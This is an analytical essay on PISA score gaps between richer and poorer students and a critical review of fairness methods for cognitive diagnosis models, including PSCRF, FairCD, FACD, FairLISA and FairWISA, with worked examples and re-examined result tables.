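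Richer students may score higher partly because they have had more chance to learn the material. PISA 2012 asked students how often they had met particular kinds of mathematics problem and how well they knew particular concepts. Using the answers, Schmidt, Burroughs and colleagues (2015) found in *The Role of Schooling in Perpetuating Educational Inequality* that richer students reported more exposure to the material, and that this accounted for roughly a third of the link between family background and mathematics scores.

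That estimate of a third could be too high or too low. Students' reports are unreliable, and the OECD anticipated this by including invented concepts such as "declarative fraction" in the list to see who would claim to know them. Schools also put students who are already good at mathematics into more demanding classes, so some of the apparent effect of opportunity reflects earlier skill.

*Do Differences in Schools' Instruction Time Explain International Achievement Gaps?* (Lavy, 2015) separates the effect of lesson time from earlier skill and family background by comparing the same student's PISA results in subjects taught for different numbers of hours. Anything constant about the student, including wealth, parents and genes, cancels out. In richer countries, an extra hour a week in a subject raised the score by about 0.06 of a standard deviation, or about six PISA points. The effect was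 much smaller in developing countries. Students might still get more hours in a subject because they have a talent for it, but this is much better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor students. It also suggests that lesson time could explain only a modest part of an 85-point gap.

Simply comparing test scores with school spending is especially misleading because governments often give extra money to schools whose students are struggling, which can make the money look useless. American researchers have avoided this problem by studying court rulings and new laws that forced states to change how they fund schools. Whether a child got better-funded schooling then depended partly on the date of a ruling, which the child's family didn't choose.

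In *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes*, Jackson, Johnson and Persico (2016) followed American children born between 1955 and 1985 into adulthood. A 10% increase in spending per pupil for all 12 years of school led to 0.31 more years of completed education and about 7% higher wages. The effects were larger for children from low-income families.

*School Finance Reform and the Distribution of Student Achievement* (Lafortune, Rothstein and Schanzenbach, 2018) studied reforms since 1990 that sent more money to low-income school districts. Ten years after a reform, test scores in those districts had risen by about 0.1 of a standard deviation relative to richer districts, around a fifth of the original gap. But the reforms did not detectably narrow the statewide gap between rich and poor students, because many poor students live in districts that aren't poor.

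In *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?*, Jackson and Mackevicius (2024) pooled the American studies that could identify the causal effect of school spending. On average, spending an extra $1,000 per pupil per year for four years raised test scores by about 0.03 standard deviations and college attendance by 2.8 percentage points.

So school spending does build skill. But 0.03 of a standard deviation is only about three points on a scale like PISA's, and nobody has shown that equal school budgets would remove most of the gap. Much of the unequal support is outside school, where it's harder to run anything like an experiment. For example, the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* finds that students do better in science when their families take an interest in their day-to-day learning, but parents may also take more interest when a child is doing well.

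### Questions that are harder for one group

To look for DIF, an analyst compares students from different groups who have the same total score. Suppose that among students who got 15 of 20 questions right, 80% of the richer ones and 60% of the poorer ones answered the ski-pass question correctly. The odds are 4 to 1 for the richer students and 1.5 to 1 for the poorer ones. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these odds is 0.98, so the question is almost one unit harder for poorer students on the scale of the one-parameter model. ETS, the American testing organisation, treats a difference of about 0.64 or more as large.

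A few questions that are unfairly hard for poorer students can't account for a gap like the one in PISA. If 2 questions in a test of 20 are half a unit too hard for poorer students, their estimated ability falls by about 0.05 units. The gap that Zhang and colleagues reported, 47% correct against 64%, would be about 0.7 units if each group were one typical student facing one typical question. If the groups were equally skilled, the average question would need to show large differential item functioning (DIF) to produce that gap.

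The standard check, differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, would miss unfairness that affects every question equally. It uses the total score to decide which students are equally skilled, and that total would be unfair by the same amount, so no question would stand out. A clean DIF result shows that the questions are consistent with each other, but not that the test is fair.

Translation creates the same problem between countries, because a question may be longer in one language or use a less familiar word. PISA has each country make two independent translations and reconcile them, but some differences remain. *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness* (Kreiner and Christensen, 2014) found that a country's place in the PISA 2006 reading ranking could change considerably depending on which questions were included.

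Since 2015, the OECD has set a separate difficulty for a question in a country and language where it is unusually hard or easy. This removes the effect of a bad translation from the country's score. But a question can also be unusually hard because schools in that country don't teach the topic, and the adjustment removes that effect too. The OECD does not adjust difficulty by family wealth.

Cognitive diagnosis models usually treat an exercise as equally difficult for every student. NeuralCD, for example, learns one set of difficulties per exercise. If a question is harder in Portuguese than in English, the model can only fit the extra wrong answers by lowering its estimates of the proficiency of students who read it in Portuguese.

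Recent PISA tests adapt to students by giving stronger ones harder questions, so the share of correct answers understates the difference in skill. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), a random 25% of students took a mathematics test that did not adapt, so that students across a wide range of skill answered the questions. Their answers are better for comparing groups.

### Effort on a test that doesn't count

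PISA has no effect on a student's grades, and some students try harder than others. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested how much effort affects scores by giving 25 mathematics questions from past PISA tests to 447 students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai. Just before the test began, they handed some students an envelope of money and told them that they would lose a little of it for each question they didn't answer correctly. These students had no time to learn anything, so any improvement had to come from effort.

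The American students attempted more questions and got more right. The Shanghai students' scores hardly changed, presumably because they were already trying. The researchers estimated that the same extra effort nationwide would have raised the American average in PISA 2012 mathematics by 22 to 24 points, moving the country from 36th to 19th. The experiment covered only a few schools, so the national figure is a rough guess, but even half that gain would greatly distort a comparison of countries.

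Effort on PISA also seems to be falling. The OECD says that in most countries, students reported trying less hard in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. On short reading-fluency questions, the share of students who gave fast, wrong answers rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, and reading scores fell more in the later parts of the test than in the early ones.

Low effort, like an unfair question, produces wrong answers from students who may have the skill. A DIF analysis is unlikely to detect low effort that affects the whole test. Response times are more useful, since a student who answers a long reading question in four seconds almost certainly didn't read it. Dropping such answers gives a better estimate of skill, although the student's teacher might want to know that the student rushed.

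### What family studies can and can't tell

If some inherited traits help people both to earn more and to do well at school, part of the link between wealth and scores would come from the genes parents pass on, not from wealth itself. Twin studies find that inheritance matters for school results. Identical twins have more similar results than fraternal twins, and researchers use the difference to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. For school achievement, it is often above half.

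That figure applies to differences among the people studied, not to the gap between two groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with seeds from one mixed bag, scattered over a plot of rich soil and a plot of poor soil. Every seed within a plot has the same soil, so the differences in height there are entirely genetic. But the difference between the plots' average heights is entirely due to the soil.

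Heritability also depends on circumstances. In *Large Cross-National Differences in Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction on Intelligence*, Tucker-Drob and Bates (2016) combined twin and family studies and found that genes accounted for less of the variation in test scores among poorer children in the United States, but not in Western Europe and Australia. This may be because poor American children more often lack the schooling they need to develop their talents.

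Adoption studies separate upbringing from inheritance more directly. *Family Environment and the Malleability of Cognitive Ability* (Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2015) compared brothers in 436 Swedish families where a biological parent had raised one and adoptive parents, who were usually better educated, had raised another. At the military entrance examination, aged 18 to 20, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average, about 0.3 of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that a more advantaged home raises test scores, although agencies select adoptive parents carefully and the study covered only men.

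Genes and upbringing are also hard to separate. Kong and colleagues (2018), in *The Nature of Nurture*, used DNA from Icelandic families to study the gene variants that parents had not passed on to a child. These variants still predicted how much education the child would get, about 30% as strongly as the inherited variants. They can only have affected the child through the parents and the home they provided, so a genetic score for education partly measures family environment.

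These studies can't explain gaps between countries, because they compare relatives who live in the same country. Changes in PISA scores over time are more informative. Between 2015 and 2025, science scores rose by 62 points in Türkiye and fell by 37 in Iceland. Who goes to school and how hard students try may account for some of that, but genes can't, since a population's genes hardly change in ten years.

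### What a gap licenses anyone to say about ability

"Ability" can mean what a student can do now, or how far the student could get with the same support as everyone else. The θ in the one-parameter model refers only to the first. If poorer students get more exercises wrong, the questions work the same way for both groups, and everyone made an effort, it is fair to say that poorer students currently have less of the skill on average. The evidence on teaching time, spending and adoption gives good reason to think that unequal support causes some of the difference, but it is not enough to say how much.

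The gap doesn't show how well poorer students could do after years of the same schools, books and lessons as richer students. Answer logs contain no observations of poorer students under those conditions, and adding more answers from the same students only makes the estimate of their present skill more precise.

Family background does not determine a particular student's score. On average across OECD countries, 12% of students in the poorest quarter score in the top quarter of their own country in science, compared with the 25% expected if background made no difference.

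A tutoring program that uses the estimate to choose a student's next fractions exercise only needs to measure the student's current skill, so a gap due to unequal support is no reason to change the estimate. But a selective school that treats the same estimate as a measure of potential will tend to admit students who have already had the most teaching.

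## Removing family wealth from proficiency estimates in Australia and Brazil

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove family wealth from a cognitive diagnosis model's proficiency estimates while keeping the useful information that comes with it. They used PISA 2015 answers from 8,485 students in Australia and 5,777 in Brazil, with an average of 29 answers per Australian student and 25 per Brazilian student. They treated each country as a separate dataset, using 70% of the answers for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

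### Did the models use wealth without having it as an input?

The table below gives the researchers' full comparison of the percentage of answers students got right and the percentage NeuralCD and KaNCD, without ESCS as an input, predicted they would get right. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

| | Poor | Middle | Wealthy | Wealth gap | Australia | Brazil | Country gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
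| Observed | 47.4 | 54.5 | 64.3 | 17.0 | 55.2 | 38.9 | 16.3 |
| NeuralCD | 51.4 | 58.6 | 67.9 | 16.5 | 59.1 | 32.9 | 26.2 |
| KaNCD | 47.8 | 55.9 | 66.4 | 18.7 | 56.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

The wealth columns seem to cover only Australia. If a quarter of the answers come from poor students, half from the middle group and a quarter from wealthy students, the average of each row matches Australia's figure. So we can't learn anything about poor Brazilians from these numbers.

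The wealth gaps give little support to the claim that the models infer wealth from the answer logs and misuse it. NeuralCD's predicted gap is half a point narrower than the real one, and its predictions were too high by 4.0 points for poor students, 4.1 for the middle group and 3.6 for wealthy students. KaNCD's predictions were 0.4 points too high for poor students and 2.1 too high for wealthy ones, which widens the gap by only about a tenth.

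A model with only answers as input also cannot give a student a lower proficiency estimate for being poor. If two students give identical answers to the same exercises, their estimates can differ only because of the random numbers that training starts from.

The researchers also trained each model with ESCS as an input, which is a better test of the claim, although they don't use it that way. If the models had already captured everything useful about wealth from the answers, adding ESCS would have changed nothing. But the AUC of the item response theory model rose from 0.798 to 0.808 in Australia and from 0.779 to 0.796 in Brazil, so ESCS contained predictive information that the model had not captured from the answers.

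Both models predicted a gap of 26 points between the two countries, when the real gap was 16. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a sign that the models took advantage of sensitive information. But they describe separate datasets and report separate results for the two countries, so they appear to have trained each model separately on each country's data. If so, the models couldn't have learned anything from a student's nationality, because all the students in each training set were from the same country.

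The extra 10 points more likely come from how the predictions were counted. The researchers call these figures predicted probabilities, but they look like the share of answers that the model marked "correct" using a 50% cutoff. Suppose ten answers each have a 39% chance of being right. About four will be right, but the model will predict that none will. A cutoff usually makes the predicted share too low where most answers are wrong, as in Brazil, and too high where most are right, as in Australia. The researchers' other scores for Australia fit this reading to within about a point of accuracy. If this reading is correct, an unbiased model would have produced a similar gap between the countries.

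### Fair and unfair routes from wealth to an estimate

Zhang and colleagues use path-specific effects, a concept from causal inference, to separate the influences of wealth they want to remove from those they want to keep. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's influence that follows particular causal paths.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along routes that people regard as unacceptable. In their hiring example, it is acceptable for gender to influence the decision through qualifications that matter for the job, but not directly. Which routes are acceptable depends on the setting. A fitness test is relevant to hiring a construction worker but not an accountant, so the route from gender through the test result to the job offer can be fair in one case and discriminatory in the other. Chiappa and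 Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, don't consider the route through department choice unfair in the case of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to this one. Race affects students' educational opportunities, which in turn affect both their preparation for college and their scores on an admissions test. An admissions committee may accept the influence of race on scores through preparation but reject its influence by other means, such as test coaching or cultural bias in the questions. If wealth takes the place of race, this is nearly the same as the distinction between unequal support and unfair questions.

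An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates a student's proficiency as:

estimate = 0.40 + 0.04 × wealthy + 0.10 × books

The variable "wealthy" is 1 for a student from a wealthy family and 0 for one from a poor family, and "books" is 1 if the student's home has more than 100 books. If 80% of wealthy homes and 30% of poor homes have more than 100 books, the average proficiency estimate is 0.52 for wealthy students and 0.43 for poor ones. The total effect of wealth is the difference, 0.09.

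If wealthy families had as many books as poor families do, the average estimate for wealthy students would be 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.47, which is 0.04 above the poor students' average. Statisticians call this 0.04, which comes through the direct route, the natural direct effect. The other 0.05 of the gap comes through books and is the total indirect effect. A developer who accepts the route through books but not the direct one would subtract 0.04 from every wealthy student's estimate. Poor and wealthy students with full bookshelves would then both get an estimate of 0.50.

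This works only if the 0.04 and the 0.10 are causal effects. Families with many books differ from other families in many ways, and if something unrecorded affects both the number of books and the test results, the data can't separate the routes. Nabi and Shpitser say that nobody can then remove the discrimination without making more assumptions. In fields like predicting reoffending, they would rather wait for a better method than accept an improper correction.

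### How the method works

Zhang and colleagues' method, PSCRF (path-specific causal reasoning framework), can be added to most cognitive diagnosis models. It starts with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. In this graph, the sensitive attribute, here family wealth, affects proficiency by two routes. The method is meant to remove the first, which runs through "fairness-related" features, and keep the second, in which the attribute and the student's own record together influence "diagnosis-related" features. Since the researchers consider the fairness-related features unfair, clearer names for the two groups are wealth features and kept features.

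Each student has a list of numbers tied to their ID, and each ESCS value has a list too. A small neural network turns the ESCS list into wealth features. A second network combines those with the student's own list to produce the kept features. The model then mixes the two:

proficiency = σ((1 − α) × kept + α × wealth)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model learns α during training. In the item response theory version for Australia, α averaged 0.20, so the kept features had most of the weight.

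The decoupled predictor gives the networks extra tasks during training, which are meant to make the two sets of features match their names. One network must use the kept features to predict five facts about the student's home, such as whether it has more than 100 books. Another must predict the true ESCS value from the wealth features, but a counterfactual value from the kept features. This is meant to remove information about ESCS from the kept features.

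Next comes the subtraction. The model makes a stand-in estimate with the student's real wealth features and the kept features of an average student. This shows what it would estimate if it knew nothing about the student except their wealth. It then subtracts part of the stand-in:

final estimate = σ(proficiency − β × stand-in)

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) had already used this kind of subtraction in models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone. On one dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport is right about 40% of the time, and a model may call green bananas yellow because most bananas are yellow. Niu and colleagues calculated the answer the model would give without the picture and subtracted it. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.7% on a test where the usual answers differ from those in the training data,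 and hardly changed on an ordinary test.

The version for students removes much less. Subtracting the whole stand-in requires β = 1, but β is learned, and it averaged 0.40 in the Australian model. Because the wealth features enter the proficiency and the stand-in in the same way, subtracting 40% of the stand-in removes only about 40% of their direct contribution. For example, a wealthy student and a poor one might both have kept features of 0.7, with wealth features of 0.8 and 0.3. If the average student's kept features are 0.55, the gap between the two students is 0.022 before the subtraction and 0.013 after it. The final σ then compresses all differences between students, whether they come from wealth or skill.

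The last component is a constraint on group averages. Zhang and colleagues sort students into disadvantaged, general and advantaged groups by ESCS and add this penalty to training:

penalty = spread of the groups' average predictions from the final estimate − spread of the groups' average predictions from the wealth features

The spread is the standard deviation of the three averages. The first term is lowest when all three groups have the same average prediction. This is a form of statistical parity, so the first term would penalize even a perfect model. The second term rewards the model for putting as much of the group difference as possible into the wealth features. This part of the method does not distinguish fair routes from unfair ones.

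The total training loss is a weighted sum of the error in predicting answers (weight 1), the error on the five home facts (0.1), the error on the ESCS tasks (0.5) and the group penalty (1). The researchers count the error in predicting answers four times, once each for predictions from the kept features alone, the wealth features alone, the mixture and the final estimate.

### Results against other methods

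The main fairness measure is how much higher the false alarm rate is for poor students than for wealthy ones. Zhang and colleagues tested their method against regularisation, which adds a penalty for unequal rates of recognised correct answers, and adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second network can guess ESCS from its lists of student numbers. These are the results for NeuralCD:

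| Version of NeuralCD | Australia: extra false alarms for poor students | Australia: AUC | Brazil: extra false alarms for poor students | Brazil: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ESCS | 10.4 points | 0.787 | 15.9 points | 0.768 |
| ESCS as an input | 20.4 | 0.791 | 31.1 | 0.772 |
| Regularisation | 8.1 | 0.786 | 12.3 | 0.767 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 0.780 | 12.3 | 0.760 |
| PSCRF | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.3 | 0.779 |

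Adding ESCS as an input doubled the extra false alarms and barely improved the AUC. Kelley's formula predicts something like this. An Australian student had about 21 answers in the training data. If the test were like the invented one used earlier to illustrate the formula, a model that used the group averages well would put two students from different groups about 6 points apart even if their answers were identical.

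PSCRF almost eliminated the difference in false alarms and had a higher AUC than any other version. Its estimates for each concept also matched students' results better. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the degree of agreement, which is how often, of two students, the one with the higher estimate on a concept did better on exercises that require it. For Australia, the degree of agreement rose from 0.625 to 0.704.

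However, NeuralCD was the best case for PSCRF. PSCRF uses ESCS as an input, so the fair comparison for accuracy is with a model that also uses it. For the other three models in the main tests, PSCRF had a lower AUC than the same model with ESCS, in both countries. In Australia it scored 0.802 against 0.808 for item response theory, 0.798 against 0.809 for a version with several abilities per student, and 0.805 against 0.808 for KaNCD. For the model with several abilities, regularisation and adversarial training both had a higher AUC than PSCRF in both countries, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the rival fairness methods predict worse than theirs.

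Niu and colleagues showed that their models had learned a misleading shortcut by removing it, which raised accuracy by 10 points on a test where the shortcut didn't help. The PISA study has no such test to show whether wealth is also a misleading shortcut. Its training and test answers come from the same students, and removing most of the wealth gap usually made predictions slightly worse, so wealth helped to predict the next answer. A test with different questions might show whether wealth also distorted the estimates of students' skill.

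The researchers report only one penalty setting for regularisation, so a heavier penalty might have worked better. Even at that setting, regularisation sometimes did as well as PSCRF. A second set of tests used the father's education as the sensitive attribute. The original differences in false alarms were smaller, at 7 to 11 points in Australia, and PSCRF cut them to 5 points or less. For the model with several abilities, regularisation left a gap of 4.5 points and PSCRF left 4.7.

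The researchers also report an "identified rate", which they describe as the share of high-achieving students from disadvantaged groups that a model finds, but their formula instead gives an F2 score for all answers from the disadvantaged group. This score combines precision with the share of correct answers recognised, giving more weight to the second. A model can raise it by predicting correct answers more often. For poor Australians, a model that always predicted a correct answer would score 0.82, higher than any of the 20 versions in the main Australian results, the best of which scored 0.75.

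### How much the group constraint does alone

To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues trained the item response theory version on the Australian data without some of the losses.

| Losses in training | Extra false alarms for poor students | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without ESCS | 8.3 points | 0.798 |
| Answer prediction only | 13.4 | 0.809 |
| Answer prediction and home facts | 12.3 | 0.809 |
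| Answer prediction and ESCS tasks | 12.9 | 0.809 |
| Answer prediction and group constraint | 0.7 | 0.802 |
| Everything except the group constraint | 14.9 | 0.809 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 0.802 |

The group constraint alone reduced the difference from 13.4 points to 0.7, which is 95% of the reduction the full method achieved, with almost the same AUC. The remaining 0.7 points could easily be noise, because with about 50,000 test answers in Australia, the margin of error on such a difference is around 1.4 points even if every answer is independent.

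Without its penalty on unequal averages, the method, including the decoupled predictor and the causal subtraction, left a difference of 14.9 points. That is worse than the ordinary model without ESCS and about the same as the ordinary model with it, which had a difference of 14.7. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty their method abuses the sensitive attribute to improve its predictions, which the causal reasoning was supposed to prevent. The penalty closes the gap, and a developer could add it to any model without a causal graph.

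The penalty on the wealth features makes some difference. When the researchers removed only that penalty, the gap reversed, and the false alarm rate was 3.2 points higher for wealthy students than for poor ones.

### What happened to the students' estimates

After treatment, both models' predictions for the Australian groups were much closer together than the students' results were.

| | Poor | Middle | Wealthy | Wealth gap |
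|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 47.4 | 54.5 | 64.3 | 17.0 |
| NeuralCD with PSCRF | 55.5 | 58.0 | 61.6 | 6.1 |
| Error | +8.1 | +3.5 | −2.8 | |
| KaNCD with PSCRF | 52.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 9.9 |
| Error | +5.5 | +1.3 | −1.6 | |

Before treatment, NeuralCD overrated all three groups by about the same amount. Afterwards, it overrated poor students by 8 points and underrated wealthy ones by nearly 3. KaNCD rated poor students almost exactly right before treatment but overrated them by 5.5 points afterwards.

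The treated models predict each group's average less accurately, but they wrongly predict incorrect answers at more similar rates for poor and wealthy students. These error rates can be roughly reconstructed from the published scores if the predicted rates are counts of yes-or-no predictions, as they seem to be. NeuralCD originally predicted that about 27% of poor students' correct answers and 17% of wealthy students' would be wrong. After treatment, the figure was about 22% for both groups. A tutor using the treated model would therefore give poor students less unnecessary practice and wealthy students more. The share of wrong answers that NeuralCD predicted would be correct rose from about 32% to 35% for poor students and fell from about 40% to 32% for wealthy students, so the tutor would also move poor students on too early slightly more often.

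An imperfect model can't equalise both kinds of mistake across groups without shrinking the predicted gap between them. Suppose it predicts "correct" for 78% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones in both groups. It would then predict "correct" for 54% of poor students' answers and 62% of wealthy students' answers, a gap of 8 points when the real one is 17. The 6-point gap after treatment therefore mostly reflects how well the model predicts and how strong the penalty is, and doesn't estimate how large the difference would be if models stopped misusing wealth.

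The gap between Australia and Brazil barely changed, falling from 26.2 to 25.0 points for NeuralCD and rising from 26.3 to 26.5 for KaNCD. This isn't surprising, because the researchers treated only ESCS and the father's education as sensitive and applied the group constraint within each country. Their introduction presents the gap as a fairness problem, but they never try to correct it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a problem for schools that base decisions on rules of this kind. They proved that when a college has a fixed number of places, admissions rules constrained by the common causal definitions of fairness almost always produce both fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could get by aiming for those goals directly. One prominent definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. The proof concerns admissions,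 not estimates of skill, but it suggests that a school that wants more poor students in its advanced class should reserve places for them or change the entry rule rather than adjust its estimates of what they know.

### Books, tablets and the index they come from

Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue for letting things like books and computers influence the estimate, because a model that discards everything related to wealth will lose information that matters for diagnosis. For this reason, they consider methods like adversarial training too coarse.

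The five items selected were those with the highest correlations with ESCS: number of books (0.42), tablets (0.40), an internet link (0.31), a computer for schoolwork (0.30) and e-book readers (0.27). The selection did not depend on whether an item helps anyone learn.

Like the number of books, the other four items are part of ESCS. Avvisati lists the questions behind the household possessions part of the index in PISA 2015, and the permitted items appear there under the same question codes. The Czech School Inspectorate's table of that part also includes all five items. The Inspectorate counts the internet link and tablets toward PISA's narrower index of family wealth as well. According to Avvisati, the internet link separates richer from poorer homes far more sharply than books for schoolwork do, scoring 2.45 against 0.59 on the scale's measure of how well an item does this.

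If the five items were uncorrelated, they would together account for 59% of the variation in ESCS. They surely overlap, and if each pair had a correlation of 0.2, the figure would be 34%. The training tasks therefore conflict, because the kept features have to predict the number of books, tablets and e-book readers in a student's home without revealing an index that the OECD calculates partly from those numbers.

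When the sensitive attribute was the father's education, the same rule permitted works of art, such as paintings, and books on art, music or design, though paintings seem unlikely to improve a student's science.

The ablation provides no evidence that the home facts improved the model's skill estimates. Adding them to answer prediction left the AUC at 0.809. Removing them from the full method raised the AUC from 0.802 to 0.806, although the difference in false alarms grew from zero to 3.2 points. If these facts had helped the model estimate skill, removing them should have lowered the AUC.

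This may be because, if books at home have made a student better at reading, the student will get more reading questions right, and a model that learns from the answers will already reflect that improvement. Knowing about the books helps only when the student has answered few questions, and then it works like any other group average in Kelley's formula.

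## Fairness methods for complete, partial and missing family data

PSCRF uses every student's ESCS value, both in training and when estimating performance. PISA collects this information, but many schools and tutoring companies don't have it. FairCD and FACD also need the sensitive attribute for every student, while FairLISA needs it for some students and FairWISA for none. The methods also define a fair estimate differently. The field is small, and Le Wu of Hefei University of Technology co-authored the papers on PSCRF, FairCD, FairLISA and FairWISA, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

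### FairCD: splitting proficiency in two

*Understanding and improving fairness in cognitive diagnosis* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested several well-known models on PISA data and found that most were unfair with respect to attributes such as region. The pattern of unfairness differed between models. The paper also analysed its causes mathematically.

Even the one-parameter model shows why some gap between groups is bound to appear. Training looks for the ability θ that makes a student's recorded answers most probable. Write r for each recorded answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and p for its predicted chance of being correct. The log-probability of the answers then changes with θ at a rate equal to the sum of (r − p). At the best θ that sum is zero, so:

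sum of predicted chances = number of correct answers

If a student got 12 of 20 questions right, their 20 predicted chances of a correct answer add up to 12. The predicted and actual totals also match across all poor students and across all wealthy students, so the gap between the two groups is exactly the same in the predictions as in the answers. Neural models don't match these totals exactly, partly because all students share the network's weights, and the gaps they predict can be wider or narrower than the actual ones.

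FairCD splits each student's proficiency into a "bias" part and a "fair" part. It trains the two parts on opposite tasks so that the bias part captures information about the sensitive attribute and the fair part stays independent of it. It uses only the fair part as the final estimate.

If the fair part is independent of wealth, its average must be the same for poor and wealthy students. If the two parts add up and the groups are equally large, a typical poor student who answers 47% of questions correctly and a typical wealthy student who answers 64% would both get an estimate of about 55%. The whole 17-point gap would go into the part that FairCD discards. Removing the gap is right if it comes from unfair questions but wrong if it comes from unequal schooling. Unlike PSCRF, which is meant to keep some of wealth's influence, FairCD is meant to remove all of it.

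### FACD: changing the student's background on paper

FACD, published in January 2026, instead uses counterfactual fairness. An estimate is counterfactually fair if it would not have changed had the student belonged to another group, with everything not caused by that membership staying the same.

The model arranges students in a graph whose links represent shared influences such as schools and regions. For each student, it picks the most influential neighbours using a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A neural network then compresses the background features of this small group into a list of numbers, with adversarial training to keep the list from revealing the group's average sensitive attribute.

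FACD then makes two altered copies of the group. One flips the student's own attribute, for example from poor to wealthy, and the other randomly changes the neighbours' attributes. The network fills in how the rest of the background data would change. Finally, FACD learns a summary of each student's background that is nearly the same for the original and the altered copies, and combines it with a proficiency estimate learned from the student's answers.

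The fairness constraint applies only to the background summary, so the model can still learn from students' answers that poor students have lower proficiency on average. FACD targets the error in Kelley's formula, where two students with identical answers get different estimates because of their families, and leaves most of a real gap in place. For a tutor, which needs to know what a student can do now, that seems a better aim than independence.

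It is harder to tell whether FACD achieves the aim. Nobody can observe the same child with richer parents, so the altered copies come from patterns in the data. If wealthy families tend to have more books, a student changed to "wealthy" may get more books, whether or not wealth is the reason those families have them.

The developers trained FACD on PISA 2015 answers from students with at least 20 responses, along with 50 background features per student. With item response theory extended to several abilities as its base model, FACD had an AUC 1.55 percentage points higher than a version with a fairness penalty. It also had the smallest differences between groups on two fairness measures with all four base models. The developers also tested FACD with parts of the method removed, but they reported only the effect on accuracy, so it isn't clear which part made the model fairer.

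In one of their comparisons, adding the background features without any fairness constraint oddly lowered the AUC of all four models, by between 0.0035 and 0.0072. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues, who developed PSCRF, found that adding ESCS raised AUC in Australia and Brazil. A well-trained model should be able to ignore features that don't help, so the fall suggests that the unconstrained models FACD was compared with were overfitting.

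### FairLISA: labels for some of the students

*FairLISA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that many people don't share personal information. The method uses data from a labelled group, whose sensitive attribute the developer knows, and an unlabelled group.

FairLISA trains two networks in turns. A filter rewrites each student's proficiency estimate, and a discriminator predicts the sensitive attribute from the rewritten estimate. For labelled students, the filter learns to make the discriminator's predictions wrong. Without a label, there is no way to tell whether a prediction is wrong, so the filter learns to make the predictions uncertain instead.

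The justification comes from information theory. Mutual information, I, measures how much one thing reveals about another, and entropy, H, measures uncertainty. For the best possible discriminator:

I(estimate, attribute) = H(attribute) − average H(discriminator's guess)

With two equally large groups, H(attribute) is 1 bit. If the discriminator is 80% sure of every student's group, its guesses have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the estimates reveal 0.28 bits about group membership. If it can be no more than 50% sure, the estimates reveal nothing about it. The right-hand side needs no labels for individual students, so the unlabelled group can contribute.

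The researchers describe the goal as a 50–50 guess, which is right only when the groups are equal in size. If 90% of families own their home, a discriminator with no information about an individual student should assign a 90% probability to home ownership, so a 50% target would make its prediction too uncertain.

They tested FairLISA on the whole PISA 2015 dataset, with 403,609 students and about 11.5 million answers. After training, they trained a new network, the attacker, to guess each student's group from the estimates. An attacker AUC of 0.5 means that the estimates give nothing away. These are the results for item response theory:

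| Version | Attacker AUC: OECD country or not | Attacker AUC: parents' education | Attacker AUC: home ownership | AUC for predicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.557 | 0.748 |
| ComFair, which uses only labelled students | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.552 | 0.738 |
| FairGNN, which guesses the missing labels | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.528 | 0.742 |
| FairLISA | 0.541 | 0.549 | 0.528 | 0.747 |

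FairLISA removed about half of what the attacker could learn, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attacker's AUC fell from 0.586 to 0.541. If the estimates follow bell curves with equal spread, the gap between the average estimates for students in OECD countries and other students shrank from about 0.31 to 0.15 standard deviations. FairGNN did almost as well, and slightly better on parents' education.

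The neural results are less reliable. The paper gives the same FairLISA attacker scores for NeuralCD and the model with several abilities, to four decimal places on all four attributes, which looks like a copying error. NeuralCD's AUC fell from 0.811 to 0.804.

The researchers also hid between 20% and 95% of the labels. With 95% hidden, several rival methods did no better than a model with no fairness method, while FairLISA beat FairGNN by up to 8%. But 5% of this dataset is about 20,000 labelled students, far more than a school has. The labelled data also contributed more than the unlabelled data to hiding the attribute. FairLISA assumes that the filtered estimates have the same distribution in both groups of students, which is doubtful if poorer families are more likely to skip a question about income.

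The attributes are crude proxies for wealth. The OECD includes Mexico but not Singapore, which is richer. The education attribute only records whether a parent went beyond primary school, and nearly all parents in many rich countries did. Home ownership is common in some poor countries, and many well-off German families rent.

### FairWISA: no labels at all

*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* explains that when developers have no sensitive attributes, they usually look for traces of the hidden groups in other information, such as the pattern of a model's errors. They often aim for equal accuracy across groups. When they have some attributes, they can also aim for other measures of group fairness.

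FairWISA, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) present in *Fair Personalized Learner Modeling Without Sensitive Attributes*, belongs to the first kind. According to Yu and colleagues, it uses a min-max objective to infer "pseudo-sensitive information", in effect a stand-in for the missing attribute, and then retrains the diagnosis model to remove the unfairness. A typical min-max method first searches for the division of students that makes the current model look most unfair, then changes the model so that this division matters less.

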